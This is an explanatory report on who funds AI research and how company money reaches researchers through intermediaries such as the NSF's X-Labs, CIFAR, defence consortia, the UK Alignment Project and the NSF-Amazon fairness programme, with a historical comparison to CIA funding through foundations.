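# Public funding of AI research and the disclosure of indirect industry money

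## Who pays for AI research and how money passes through intermediaries

Companies, public funders and philanthropists pay for research on artificial intelligence (AI). Companies mostly fund work by their own staff. Public funders are government bodies that spend tax money on research, such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) or UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Philanthropists include charitable foundations and rich individuals. Much of the money goes directly from payer to researcher, but some passes through intermediaries. A government may pay a charity to run a grant programme, or a company may give to a foundation that then funds a university laboratory. In these cases the researcher deals only with the last organisation to handle the money. This matters most when the original payer has a stake in the results.

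### Who pays

Companies in the United States spent $62.4bn of their own money on AI research and development (R&D) in 2023, and did another $2.4bn of AI work that others paid for. These figures come from *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*, which is based on an annual survey by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), an office within the NSF. NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, put federal spending on AI R&D at $3.1bn for fiscal year 2023, about a twentieth of companies' own spending.

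Both numbers are uncertain. More than half of the company estimate rests on adjustments for firms that did not answer, and NITRD describes its series as non-defence, so some military work is probably missing. The company figure is also old for this industry, and it was rising fast. NCSES's *U.S. Business R&D* gives $37.0bn for 2022 and a comparable $64.8bn for 2023. Some firms tightened their reporting in 2023, but NCSES found that this lowered the totals, so it cannot explain the increase. Even so, only an enormous error would bring the company and government figures close together.

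Federal spending on AI research has risen but may now be falling. NITRD (2026) reports about $3.9bn for fiscal 2024, an estimated $4.2bn for 2025 and a White House request of $2.8bn for 2026, though it notes that actual spending tends to exceed requests. Scientific American reported that the government pledged $5bn for AI in science while overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027.

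The twenty-to-one ratio is a poor guide to who pays for research at universities, however. Across all subjects, about 80% of what US companies spent on their own R&D in 2023 went on development, which means making or improving products, and only 6% on basic research. The federal government remains the largest funder of basic research, with 40.6% of the total in 2024, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies. NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures* shows that US universities spent $3.96bn on computing research in fiscal 2024. The federal government supplied 66% of it, the universities themselves 22%, business 5% and non-profit organisations 3%. These shares cover all of computing, not just AI, but the non-profit share is the closest figure for philanthropy in these official tables.

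University funding figures also record who paid the university, which is not always where the money started. The survey behind them asks universities how much they received through another institution or passed on to one. But its source categories are federal, state and local, business, non-profit, institutional and other (NCSES, 2025), and none of these identifies company money that arrives through a foundation. Even direct payments are hard to measure. Companies reported paying US universities $355m for research in 2023 and giving them another $53m, across all fields. Universities reported receiving $6.4bn from business in fiscal 2024. The two surveys differ in year and method, and neither should be treated as a full count of company money at universities.

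### Words for money that changes hands

An *interested party* is a person or organisation that stands to gain or lose from what the research finds. For example, if a laboratory is testing an AI company's product, both the company and its rivals are interested parties. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) recounts how Google questioned critical work by a non-profit, the Campaign for Accountability, because Oracle, another technology company, funded it, the same argument that critics make about Google's funding.

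An *intermediary* receives money from one party and passes it to researchers, so the grant carries the intermediary's name instead of the original payer's. Intermediaries include foundations, charities that run programmes for a government, and public programmes that accept company contributions. *Indirect funding* is support that reaches a researcher through one or more intermediaries.

Money given to an intermediary is *earmarked* if it comes with an instruction about who should get it or what it should pay for. The original payer still makes that choice, even if someone else's name is on the award letter. An *unrestricted gift* goes to a researcher or a university with no promised work in return, though a researcher who hopes for another gift may not feel entirely free. *In-kind support* is help other than cash, such as computing time, access to a model, data, or seconded staff (employees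 on loan). For some research it matters more than cash, because even a well-funded laboratory cannot study a company's private systems unless the company gives it access.

### How common industry ties are

Authors' company affiliations are much easier to count than payments, so most counts start there. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) covers natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. It sorts authors' affiliations into industry and non-industry for nearly everything published in the field's main conferences and journals since 2000. Of 58,687 papers, 27.65% had at least one industry author. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than one in three in 2024. Only 2.68% of all papers were written entirely by company staff, so about nine in ten of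 the industry papers were joint work with people outside industry.

Other counts show the same trend at different levels. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) counted only staff of the 100 largest technology companies, who appeared on 5% of papers at ACL, a leading NLP conference, in 2013–2015 and on 20% in 2019–2021. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) found industry affiliations on 44 of 100 randomly chosen papers from the 2022 meeting of EMNLP, another leading conference. With a sample of 100, that figure could easily be off by ten percentage points, and the studies define "industry" differently.

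All of this measures employment, which authors normally disclose under the paper's title, but funding is harder to see. Gnewuch and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, estimated it using a database that extracts funders' names mainly from papers' acknowledgements, where authors thank their funders. At ten top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, 10% of papers listed a company as a funder, 51% listed only public or non-profit funders, and the rest listed none. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

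Gnewuch and colleagues treat their funding data as a lower bound, which it must be because their database omits unacknowledged payments. They also class a funder as industry only if it is neither public nor non-profit, so a foundation that relies on company donations would ordinarily be classed as non-profit.

Abdalla and Abdalla took a third approach, examining people rather than papers. They searched the websites and CVs of tenure-track computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for awards or grants from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among those who had published on the ethics or fairness of AI since 2015, 33 disclosed enough to judge, and 19 of the 33 (58%) had at some point received money directly from one of the companies. If student funding and past jobs, including internships, are also counted, 32 of the 33 had ties to the companies.

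This well-known count is uncertain because another 16 ethics researchers published too little about their funding to classify. The true share with direct funding at these four universities could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. The count includes ties from a researcher's whole career and treats a summer internship the same as a current grant. The figure was also 58% for all AI researchers in the sample, and 52% for all the computer scientists, so the data fit the explanation that companies fund computer science generally at least as well as the explanation that they seek out their critics. The count dates from 2020 and covers four elite departments, so it is better treated as a historical figure than as a current rate.

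### A conflict is not a bias

A *conflict of interest* is a situation in which a secondary interest, usually money, could sway a professional judgement, whether or not it does. Bosten and Kleinberg use a similar definition and also stress that having a conflict does not imply acting on it. A judge whose sister is suing someone may be able to rule fairly on the case, but still has a conflict and steps aside, because nobody else could check whether the relationship influenced the ruling.

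Research is biased if a conflicting interest changed its findings or the choice of what to study. Establishing a conflict requires only knowing who paid whom, but establishing bias requires comparing many studies with and without the money, or catching someone distorting the work. The percentages above are large, but they don't directly show whether the research is any good. Bosten and Kleinberg take no position on whether the conflicts they count do harm, and Abdalla and Abdalla write that they do not mean to question anyone's integrity.

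There are three broad ways to handle a conflict of interest. The mildest is to disclose it, which lets readers judge the tie for themselves but leaves it in place. The second is to manage it by keeping the money but limiting its influence, for example by giving a company no vote on which proposals win, or by having someone without the tie analyse the data. The strictest is to forbid the tie, as a university might by barring a laboratory from taking money from any company whose products it tests.

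Abdalla and Abdalla lean towards "sequestration", a term they borrow from the medical ethics debate, where it means "eliminating or at least severely curtailing relationships" between industry and professionals. They argue that money can influence people without their knowledge, and that a declaration at the end of a paper does not prevent this. They acknowledge that companies guard their systems as trade secrets, so a researcher who cuts every tie may be unable to study those systems at all. They therefore propose legislation that would force companies to give unaffiliated academics access. Without such a law, a ban on industry ties could exclude some of the people best placed to find problems.

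An author can declare a financial tie, a university can manage it, or a rule can forbid it, but all three remedies require someone to know that the tie exists.

### An invented funding chain

Suppose a company that sells an AI model gives $10m to a foundation, whose income that year is $50m including the gift. The company also pays $5m into a public research programme worth $25m in total. A university laboratory that studies AI models, including the company's, has a budget of $5m: $2m from the foundation, $1m from the public programme and $2m from other public grants that contain no company money. When the laboratory publishes a paper, it thanks the foundation and the public funders in the acknowledgements but does not name the company anywhere.

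| Party | What it knows | What it may well not know |
|---|---|---|
| The company | What it paid to the foundation and to the programme, and whether it earmarked either sum | Which laboratories the money reached |
| The foundation | That the company supplied a fifth of its income, and that the laboratory got $2m | That the company also stands behind another of the laboratory's grants |
| The public programme | That the company supplied a fifth of its money, and that the laboratory got $1m | Who gives to the foundation |
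| The laboratory | That the foundation, the programme and other public funders pay it | That the company gave to either body, unless somebody has published the fact |
| A reader of the paper | The names in the acknowledgements | That a company paid anything to anyone |

Only the two intermediaries can connect a company payment to a grant, and each can do so only for money that went through its own accounts. Anywhere from none to $3m of the laboratory's $5m could have originally come from the company, depending on whether there were earmarks and how one counts pooled money.

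The laboratory openly thanked all its funders, as authors normally do. Yet Bosten and Kleinberg's method would label the paper academic because no author works for a company, and the method of Gnewuch and colleagues would count it among the 51% with public or non-profit funding.

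## Why governments pay for AI research through other bodies

Governments could pay AI researchers directly. Paying through another body usually adds costs and makes the money harder to follow, so officials need a reason to do it. They say an outside body may move faster, pay salaries that the civil service can't, avoid procurement rules and understand the science better. They also say it can keep ministers out of decisions about individual grants, send money across borders and pool contributions from several funders. In practice, some of these reasons are much stronger than others.

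### X-Labs and "other transactions"

In December 2025 the NSF launched Tech Labs, a programme for independent research teams outside universities and companies. It later renamed the programme X-Labs and in May 2026 announced $1.5bn for it over ten years. The first two topics were scientific instruments and quantum systems. The NSF added AI for physical systems in September, so AI is only one part of the programme.

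NSF pays the teams through "other transaction" agreements. NSF (2026) explained to applicants that these are neither grants nor standard government contracts, so the usual rules for both don't apply and the two sides negotiate their own terms. In 2022, Congress gave NSF the power to use these agreements. Zhang (2025), in *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams*, quoted an NSF official who expected the arrangement to bring more autonomy and less paperwork.

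A team first sends NSF a proposal of up to eight pages and a separate statement of its conflicts of interest. NSF invites the best teams to give presentations, which federal employees and outside experts review. NSF staff then rank the teams, and an NSF official makes the final choice. NSF signs a contract with one lead organisation per team. The first award is at most $1.5m and covers nine to twelve months of preparation. Teams that pass another review can get up to $50m a year for two or three years, with possible renewal. NSF pays in instalments as the team reaches agreed milestones.

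NSF therefore chooses the main researchers, and it must approve any change to the senior staff. It has much less control over where the money goes next. The lead organisation may hire subcontractors, including ones not in the proposal, and NSF has no contract with any of them. NSF also expects each team to be independent of any parent institution, such as a university. The team must control its own spending, hiring, salaries and partnerships.

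The main argument for paying through other bodies is speed. NSF (2025) promised that scientists would not have to repeatedly stop work to apply for new grants. The programme itself has been slower than planned. According to Zhang, NSF expected to select teams in the first half of 2026 but named the first seven, all in scientific instruments, only in December. The large awards for quantum research are due to start in September 2027. New programmes are often slow to set up, and the funded teams may still work faster than a university laboratory would, but it is too early to know.

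X-Labs resembles an earlier proposal by Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* proposes 25 laboratories, each receiving $10m to $50m a year for seven years. They would have "minimal reporting overhead", and philanthropists might match the government's money. The institute itself has philanthropic backing. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress General Support* (2023) records grants totalling $9.3m over three years.

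One kind of award in the proposal, the X03, would fund regranting organisations, which would pass the government money on to researchers of their choice. The case for this is that review panels tend to favour safe proposals, while a well-connected scout might spot a good idea years before the panels do. Government would judge a regranter on its whole portfolio, as investors do, because many of the individual grants should fail. That is reasonable, but it would also make it harder to notice if a few grants went to the scout's friends, or to work that suited one of the regranter's other donors.

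NSF has not adopted the X03. Its rules have no category for regranting, and they exclude teams that pursue several lines of research without one defined mission. However, the non-profit Convergent Research, one of the proposal's models for the X03, is set to receive X-Labs money. It has launched ten research organisations with hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists, according to an essay published by the Federation of American Scientists. It is the lead organisation for Theia Labs, one of NSF's first seven teams. NSF would be paying it to run that laboratory, though, not to choose others.

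### A charity that chooses the projects

Canada has handed over more of the decision. CIFAR, a research charity based in Toronto, has helped to run the country's national AI strategy since 2017. When the federal government set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) in 2024, it gave CIFAR C$27m for the part of the institute's work that outside researchers lead. CIFAR said it would steer that part itself. The government has an agreement with CIFAR, which makes the awards to researchers.

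A council that meets monthly advises CIFAR on the programme. When CIFAR advertised three seats on the council in 2024, it welcomed people from "any discipline or sector", which would include AI companies. The programme's leaders also have a say in what counts as AI safety. Its co-directors told Lowey (2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*) that they would focus at first on current and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a much more intelligent AI could threaten human survival. Reasonable people disagree about that choice, which was made by a charity rather than a minister.

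The public record of this funding is fairly good. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) reported ten grants of C$100,000 each and named the Canadian government as the funder. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reported that the programme awarded C$2.4m to 12 projects in 2025. Anyone can trace this money from the government to the projects without filing a request.

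Funding research through another body keeps ministers out of decisions about individual grants, which matters if the research might embarrass the government or an industry it wants to attract. But ministers still decide how much money to distribute this way. In September 2026 the federal government put C$150m into LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build a new kind of AI model (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). The government chose the recipient itself, and the sum was over 60 times what CIFAR's safety programme awarded in 2025.

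CIFAR also lets Canada join shared international programmes while supporting its own researchers. It paid for four Canadian projects within the UK-led Alignment Project, at C$165,000 each for the first year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Governments can fund work abroad without a shared programme, though. Germany, for example, is also putting €100m into LawZero.

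### Defence consortia and their managers

The US Department of Defense (DOD) uses intermediaries on a far larger scale. Most of the money it spends through them has gone to weapons prototypes and COVID-19 vaccines, not AI research, but auditors have examined this spending closely, so it is a useful example of what happens to records when an intermediary manages public money.

A defence consortium is a group of companies, universities and non-profits with an interest in some technology. Most consortia charge dues. A management organisation, usually a non-profit, runs the group and may run several others. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has studied this system repeatedly. *Other Transaction Agreements* (GAO, 2022) explains how it works. The Department of Defense (DOD) first signs a general agreement with the manager. When DOD wants something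 built, the manager sends the request to the members, collects their proposals and checks that the proposals follow the rules. DOD picks the winner but typically awards the project to the manager, which then issues a sub-award to the winner. Sometimes DOD awards the project to the member directly.

Consortium managers offer some benefits. Space Force officials told GAO that one request drew 20 proposals instead of the usual seven. Other officials valued having the manager handle the administration. But DARPA, the defence agency for breakthrough technologies, makes little use of consortia. Its officials said it can attract companies and universities without help, has the staff to do the administration, and would prefer to spend the manager's fee on research. This suggests that managers mostly make up for skills and staff that an agency lacks.

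Records of these awards have been poor. In 2021 DOD's inspector general examined 13 consortium awards worth nearly $25bn. Washington Technology's *Spending through OTAs lack of guidance, data, IG finds* (2021) reported that the inspector general had found DOD had no accurate count of consortium awards or their value. At the time, the federal contracts database generally listed the consortium's manager as the recipient and did not show which member was doing the work.

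In June 2022 the government added fields for the members' names, which helped. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) checked 2,431 records from fiscal years 2023 and 2024 and found that 395, or 16%, still wrongly listed the manager as the organisation doing the work. That is a share of records, so the share of the money could be higher or lower. One manager, Advanced Technology International, appears in the data for 2021–2024 as the recipient of $15.5bn, although it passed most of that on.

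Officials can enter each project in the database as a new award or as a change to the original agreement with the manager. If they enter it as a change, the database copies the old details and they can't add the member's name. In 2019 the Army ordered its staff to give every project its own number, but it withdrew the order four months later after some staff objected that it would stop them from funding many projects at once. DOD usually has the names in the files of the officials who manage each agreement, but Congress and the public can't search those files.

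As of January 2025, DOD still could not track how much money each consortium had received, according to GAO. Research agreements, unlike prototype agreements, go into a database that doesn't separate them from other kinds of assistance, so GAO could not work out their total value.

### How the trail fades

With an ordinary US federal grant, the public can usually follow the money one step further. If a university passes on $30,000 or more of its grant, it generally has to report the sub-award, and the government publishes it. If the second recipient passes money to a third, that duty no longer applies. In an "other transaction" agreement, the parties decide what must be reported. NSF asks for letters from the subcontractors in an X-Labs proposal, and teams must tell it about subcontractors' conflicts of interest, including any that arise later. But its solicitation doesn't mention publishing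 any of this, so NSF may know much more than the public does.

Freedom-of-information law gives people a right to see records that a government agency holds, but it may not cover the files of organisations the agency funds. The official X-Labs notice, reproduced in Govly's *NSF X-Labs Initiative* (2026), warns applicants that the government may have to release what they submit. But in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) the US Supreme Court ruled that a private organisation's files don't become agency records just because a federal grant paid for the work. In Canada, the Access to Information Act covers the department that funds CIFAR but not the charity itself. Parliament could extend the Act to CIFAR, as a 2006 law did for several foundations that distribute public money, including the Canada Foundation for Innovation.

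Auditing also changes, because NSF will pay X-Labs for reaching milestones and so needs to check what a team has achieved more than how it spent each dollar. That suits a funder that wants to buy results, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know where the money went. DOD officials told GAO that standard contracts give them more insight into contractors' costs than other transaction agreements do.

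Suppose an X-Lab gets $20m a year and pays a non-profit $2m for part of the work, and the non-profit then pays a university laboratory $300,000. NSF will have announced the X-Lab and its lead organisation. NSF will know about the non-profit if the proposal included it, but may have no document that mentions the university laboratory. The laboratory might well thank only the non-profit in its papers.

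### The CIA's foundations

The government discloses its funding in all of these programmes, but in the 1950s and 1960s the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used intermediaries to hide its own. It gave money to private foundations, some genuine and some existing in little more than name, which then made grants to student groups, cultural organisations and researchers. Two of the best-known recipients were the National Student Association, which represented American student governments, and the Congress for Cultural Freedom, which ran magazines and conferences for anti-communist intellectuals.

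A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and published its final report in 1976. The Church Committee looked at 700 grants of over $10,000 that 164 foundations made between 1963 and 1966, excluding the three largest funders, Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie. At least 108 of the grants, or 15%, involved CIA money. So did nearly half of the foundations' grants for international activities and more than a third of those in the physical, life and social sciences.

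The CIA valued genuine foundations because they were plausible donors. According to a 1966 agency study that the committee quoted, they worked especially well for membership organisations, which had to convince their "unwitting members" that their income was private. Hiding the source could also attract more public money. In 1977 the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, told a Senate hearing that the agency had once given $375,000 to a private medical institution's building fund through an intermediary. The institution did not know where the money came from, and the federal government matched the gift because it looked private.

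Part of the system became public in 1964, when Representative Wright Patman, who was investigating foundations' tax affairs, identified the J. M. Kaplan Fund as a CIA conduit. Little changed until February 1967, when *Ramparts* magazine exposed the CIA's payments to the National Student Association. President Lyndon Johnson asked a committee under Nicholas Katzenbach, a senior State Department official, to review the practice. In March Johnson accepted its recommendation that federal agencies give no "covert financial assistance or support, direct or indirect" to American educational or private voluntary organisations. The committee also wanted a new body to openly fund worthwhile work overseas.

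According to the Church Committee, the CIA told its staff that the ban still let them deal secretly with American companies and fund international organisations based abroad. The policy also covered institutions but not individuals, and the agency was still using several hundred American academics in 1976.

There is no sign that X-Labs, CIFAR or the defence consortia are hiding a payer. But when only the last payer is named, readers today can't easily tell whether the money originally came from someone else, just as someone who saw a foundation's name on a grant in 1965 couldn't easily tell whether the money was really the foundation's.

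### When an intermediary makes sense, and when secrecy does

The best reasons for using an intermediary are to pool money and to keep ministers out of grant decisions. If several governments run one programme, somebody has to hold the money or coordinate the awards, and ministers can't stay out of grant decisions unless someone else makes them. The need for technical judgement is a good reason for an agency without experts, but not for one like DARPA. Avoiding pay and procurement rules is a weaker reason, because a legislature can change those rules for its own agencies. Congress did so when it allowed agreements known as "other transactions", which don't require an intermediary to manage them. DOD awarded about half of its prototype money under these agreements from 2021 to 2024 without a consortium.

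None of these reasons requires hiding who paid. CIFAR, for example, names the Canadian government as its funder and still runs the programme itself. Keeping good records takes staff time, as the Army found, but that justifies improving the database rather than omitting the names.

Keeping the source of funding secret needs its own justification. A government may have to keep a classified project out of public records, and a researcher in an authoritarian country might go to prison for accepting foreign money. One could also argue that researchers who don't know who is paying can't slant their results to please the payer. I think that argument has some force, but a funder could get the same benefit by staying anonymous only until the results are out. The CIA's reason was that people would have trusted the recipients less if they had known about the money. That is a bad reason for secrecy in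 research, because readers need to know who paid to decide how far to trust the findings.

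## How company money enters public AI research programmes

Governments also act as intermediaries, taking money from AI companies and passing it on to researchers through public programmes. Companies give to private non-profits too, but a public programme can offer them the government's review process and the trust that people place in it. Some programmes protect that trust with a *selection firewall*, a rule that co-funders take no part in choosing which proposals receive money. The rule is useful, but a company can still influence research in several other ways.

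### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation in the British government's science department. On 30 July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project started with over £15m. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1m and for a share of up to £5m in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Private investors would offer venture capital to start-ups.

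This was a lot of money for a small field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the roughly $12m that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had put into technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. (Transformer, an AI news site, disclosed that Open Philanthropy is also its own main funder.)

In February 2026 the fund grew to £27m. OpenAI gave £5.6m, nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. Microsoft joined at the same time, but the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, gives no figure for Microsoft's contribution.

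*The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists 16 backers, including AISI itself. Four are companies that sell AI models or computing: OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and Anthropic. Five are public bodies: AISI, its Canadian and Australian counterparts, UK Research and Innovation, and ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research. The other seven are charities, philanthropic funds and investors: CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

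AISI did not break the £27m down by backer when it announced the total. Figures are public for OpenAI's grant, AWS's credits and CIFAR's payments to Canadian projects, but not for most of the other contributions. Transformer reported that Anthropic was also providing computing, without saying how much. It is unclear whether the £27m includes AWS's credits. If it does, OpenAI and AWS together supplied up to 39% of the fund.

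### How 800 applications became 60 grants

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Applicants first submitted a short proposal. AISI's "research sponsors", who also advise the projects, judged these on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. AISI shortlisted 101, and the sponsors then spent several weeks helping applicants improve their plans and budgets.

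According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a panel without the sponsors would review the full proposals, and a selection board would then make the final decision. Sixty projects, more than half of those shortlisted, won funding. Most of the rejections came at the first stage, when AISI turned away about seven in eight applicants.

The companies may have had a say at the second stage. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI told applicants that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. So the Alignment Project has no selection firewall. AISI did not say which funders would do this or how much their scores would count. Perhaps only the public and charitable backers did. CIFAR had an obvious reason to score applications because it paid for four Canadian projects.

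OpenAI promised in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant would not influence the selection process and would pay for more projects that had already passed review. The dates support this, because full applications were due in October 2025, four months before OpenAI announced its grant. But this is OpenAI's promise, not a rule of the programme, and it doesn't cover the other three companies.

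The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote the list of research topics, asking for work on either how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, or how to design systems that don't try. *Our priority research areas* also pointed applicants to lists of ideas from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research, though AISI welcomed other ideas. AI companies want these problems solved. The UK government argued at the launch that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, which would benefit companies as well as the public. The topics are still good ones, since almost everybody would gain from progress on them. But a researcher who wanted to study whether companies should build such systems at all would have found it harder to propose a project that matched the list.

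The UK AI Security Institute says seven outside advisers guide the project's "direction and research focus". One of them, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. The institute's website and the government's press releases list only his post at Carnegie Mellon University; the publication Transformer mentioned his OpenAI role. The government did disclose that another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. A third adviser, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which won one of the 60 grants.

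There is no sign that any adviser misused the position. AISI describes their job as guiding the project's direction, which is different from choosing who gets funded, and Kolter was already an adviser when OpenAI became a backer. Still, both Kolter and Bengio have a conflict of interest, and the government could have disclosed Kolter's by adding a few words to a list.

AISI's guidance for applicants contains very little about conflicts of interest. AISI promised in one sentence to consider them from the first stage onwards. It also kept research sponsors off the final panel, in case they favoured projects they had helped to write, and required applicants to declare any other funding. AISI may well have a fuller internal policy, but the guidance doesn't show whether such a policy covers the advisers or the companies.

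### What a grantee can find out

AISI answered a question for applicants about which organisation was "ultimately funding" the project. It said that a coalition of partners paid for the grants and that AISI, which led the coalition, got its own money from the science department. Applicants could look up the partners, but they couldn't tell from this answer whether a company would be paying for their own project.

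Successful applicants may have learned more about who was funding them. Their university or employer signs an agreement with "the funder(s)", and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How to apply* warned that other funders might set different terms. A researcher whose agreement is with Microsoft, for example, would know that Microsoft was a funder. But a company can also pay through another organisation. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps to administer OpenAI's grant and appears on the list of backers under its own name. A researcher who received some of OpenAI's money might therefore see only Renaissance's or AISI's name on the paperwork.

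When AISI announced the 60 awards, it described three projects in detail but did not say which backer was paying for any of them. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper about a way of teaching a model good behaviour partway through its training, acknowledges the "UK AI Security Institute Alignment Project" and Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. OpenAI, which supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, has published its own research on the same technique. A careful reader could find OpenAI named on the project's website but would still not know whether any of its money had reached the paper's researchers, who may not know either.

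In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer. By August, AISI had changed the project's website to say that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. The website also listed the first round's awards as totalling over £27m, which was the whole fund. If that figure is right, AISI would have needed new money from its backers to run another round.

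### Amazon and the fairness programme

NSF had already tried a more guarded arrangement in 2019, when it started a programme with Amazon on fairness in AI, which includes the study of systems that work worse for some groups than for others. The NSF official Henry Kautz said in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* that each side planned to give about $10m over three years. Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* counted 21 funded projects after the first two years. NSF called for a third round of proposals in 2021.

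Amazon was an interested party. In January 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had reported that Amazon's face analysis software misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Amazon disputed their methods. Applicants to the new programme might well want to run similar tests.

*NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, the National Science Foundation's 2021 call for proposals, kept Amazon out of the selection of projects. Amazon could not take part in the reviews, observe them or see any proposal. NSF would give it only totals, such as the number of proposals and how many received each rating. After choosing the winners, NSF would send Amazon their names, institutions and NSF budgets. Amazon would then pay its share directly, through a contract or a gift.

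Amazon's staff could still advise a project if the researchers asked, or if NSF asked and the researchers agreed, and they could take on students as interns. NSF specified that nobody had to follow the staff's advice or use Amazon's products, and that researchers should not tell Amazon anything they didn't intend to publish. Someone who worked part-time for Amazon could join a research team if their main job was elsewhere and they took part only in that main job.

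The programme was fairly open about who was paying. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon told the winners how much would come from each, and the winners had to acknowledge both in their papers. The public award records were less complete. The *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, published by NSF, warned that the listed budgets covered only NSF's part, so anyone who added them up would miss Amazon's money, which was about half of the total.

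The two programmes treated researchers differently once their projects had won funding. The terms below come from AISI's answers to applicants and NSF's 2021 call for proposals.

| Subject | Alignment Project | NSF-Amazon programme |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing results | Any limits depend on the funder and the project | Researchers must publish promptly, but may wait to file patents |
| Rights to inventions | Researchers keep ownership; the project gets a free licence that it can extend to others | Researchers may file patents; NSF and Amazon each get a free licence that they can extend to others |
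| Reports and meetings | Usually monthly calls with an AISI research sponsor, plus milestone reports | Annual reports to NSF; Amazon may also require reports, meetings and site visits |
| Software | No general open-source rule in the answers | Researchers must release their code under a permissive open-source licence |

NSF's publishing rule is better than AISI's advice, which was to check a funder's requirements before releasing results. That could cause trouble if the funder disliked the results. However, AISI said that standard reporting rules would generally apply to grants, and that commercial limits were more likely for projects with venture capital. NSF's software rule also helps the public, but it suits Amazon too. It allows licences that let a company build the code into a closed product, and normally excludes those that would force the company to share its own changes.

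### The objections to Amazon's role

Researchers disagreed from the start about Amazon's co-sponsored programme of research on fairness in AI. Some were glad to see the subject get more attention, while others worried about conflicts of interest among people who would be studying Amazon and its competitors, The Star reported in *Amazon's role in co-sponsoring research on fairness in AI draws mixed reaction* (2019).

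Nicholas Weber, who studies research funding at the University of Washington, told Government Technology that companies like Amazon were "more or less piggybacking" on NSF's peer review. He also pointed out that researchers who refuse company money might not apply. This is a serious problem for a public programme, because those researchers would lose access to federal money in their own field, and they are probably more likely than most to criticise the company. Even if NSF reviewed every application fairly, it could fund a set of projects less critical of the company because some of the critics did not apply.

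According to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*, other critics noted that after the review, Amazon could examine budgets and negotiate terms before signing an agreement, and could provide advisers to the projects.

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, argued more broadly in the journal *Nature* that companies "cannot retain the power they have gained to frame research" on the effects of their own systems (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, 2019). He wanted public money for this research and wanted governments to make companies share their data with independent researchers.

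NSF replied by email to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research*. It said that Amazon would not select proposals, that the results would be open to everyone, and that Amazon's researchers would advise only people who consented. It also said that partnerships with companies bring real-world problems to university researchers. The reply was a good answer to fears that Amazon would pick its friends or control their work, but it did not address Benkler's complaint about who decides what to study. If anything, NSF's last argument supported his point, because a company that brings the problems helps frame the research.

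NSF later wrote in *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* that it and Amazon "struck up a conversation" that led to a programme on fairness. In its 2021 call for proposals, NSF predicted that the projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". That is a reasonable aim if the systems deserve to be accepted. Research on fairness might also find that a company should withdraw a product. NSF did not forbid such work in the call, but it did not ask for it either.

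### Public programmes that run on company computers

Companies often contribute computing instead of cash. In January 2024 NSF launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computers, AI models and data. The pilot began with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and philanthropic organisations. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, pledged computing and software worth $30m, and Microsoft pledged $20m in cloud credits.

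A cloud company can give researchers $20m of credits for less than $20m, because it pays the cost of running the machines rather than the retail price. The researchers may still get the full benefit if they would otherwise have had to buy the same computing. But it makes little sense to add the face value of credits to cash grants and treat the total as money spent.

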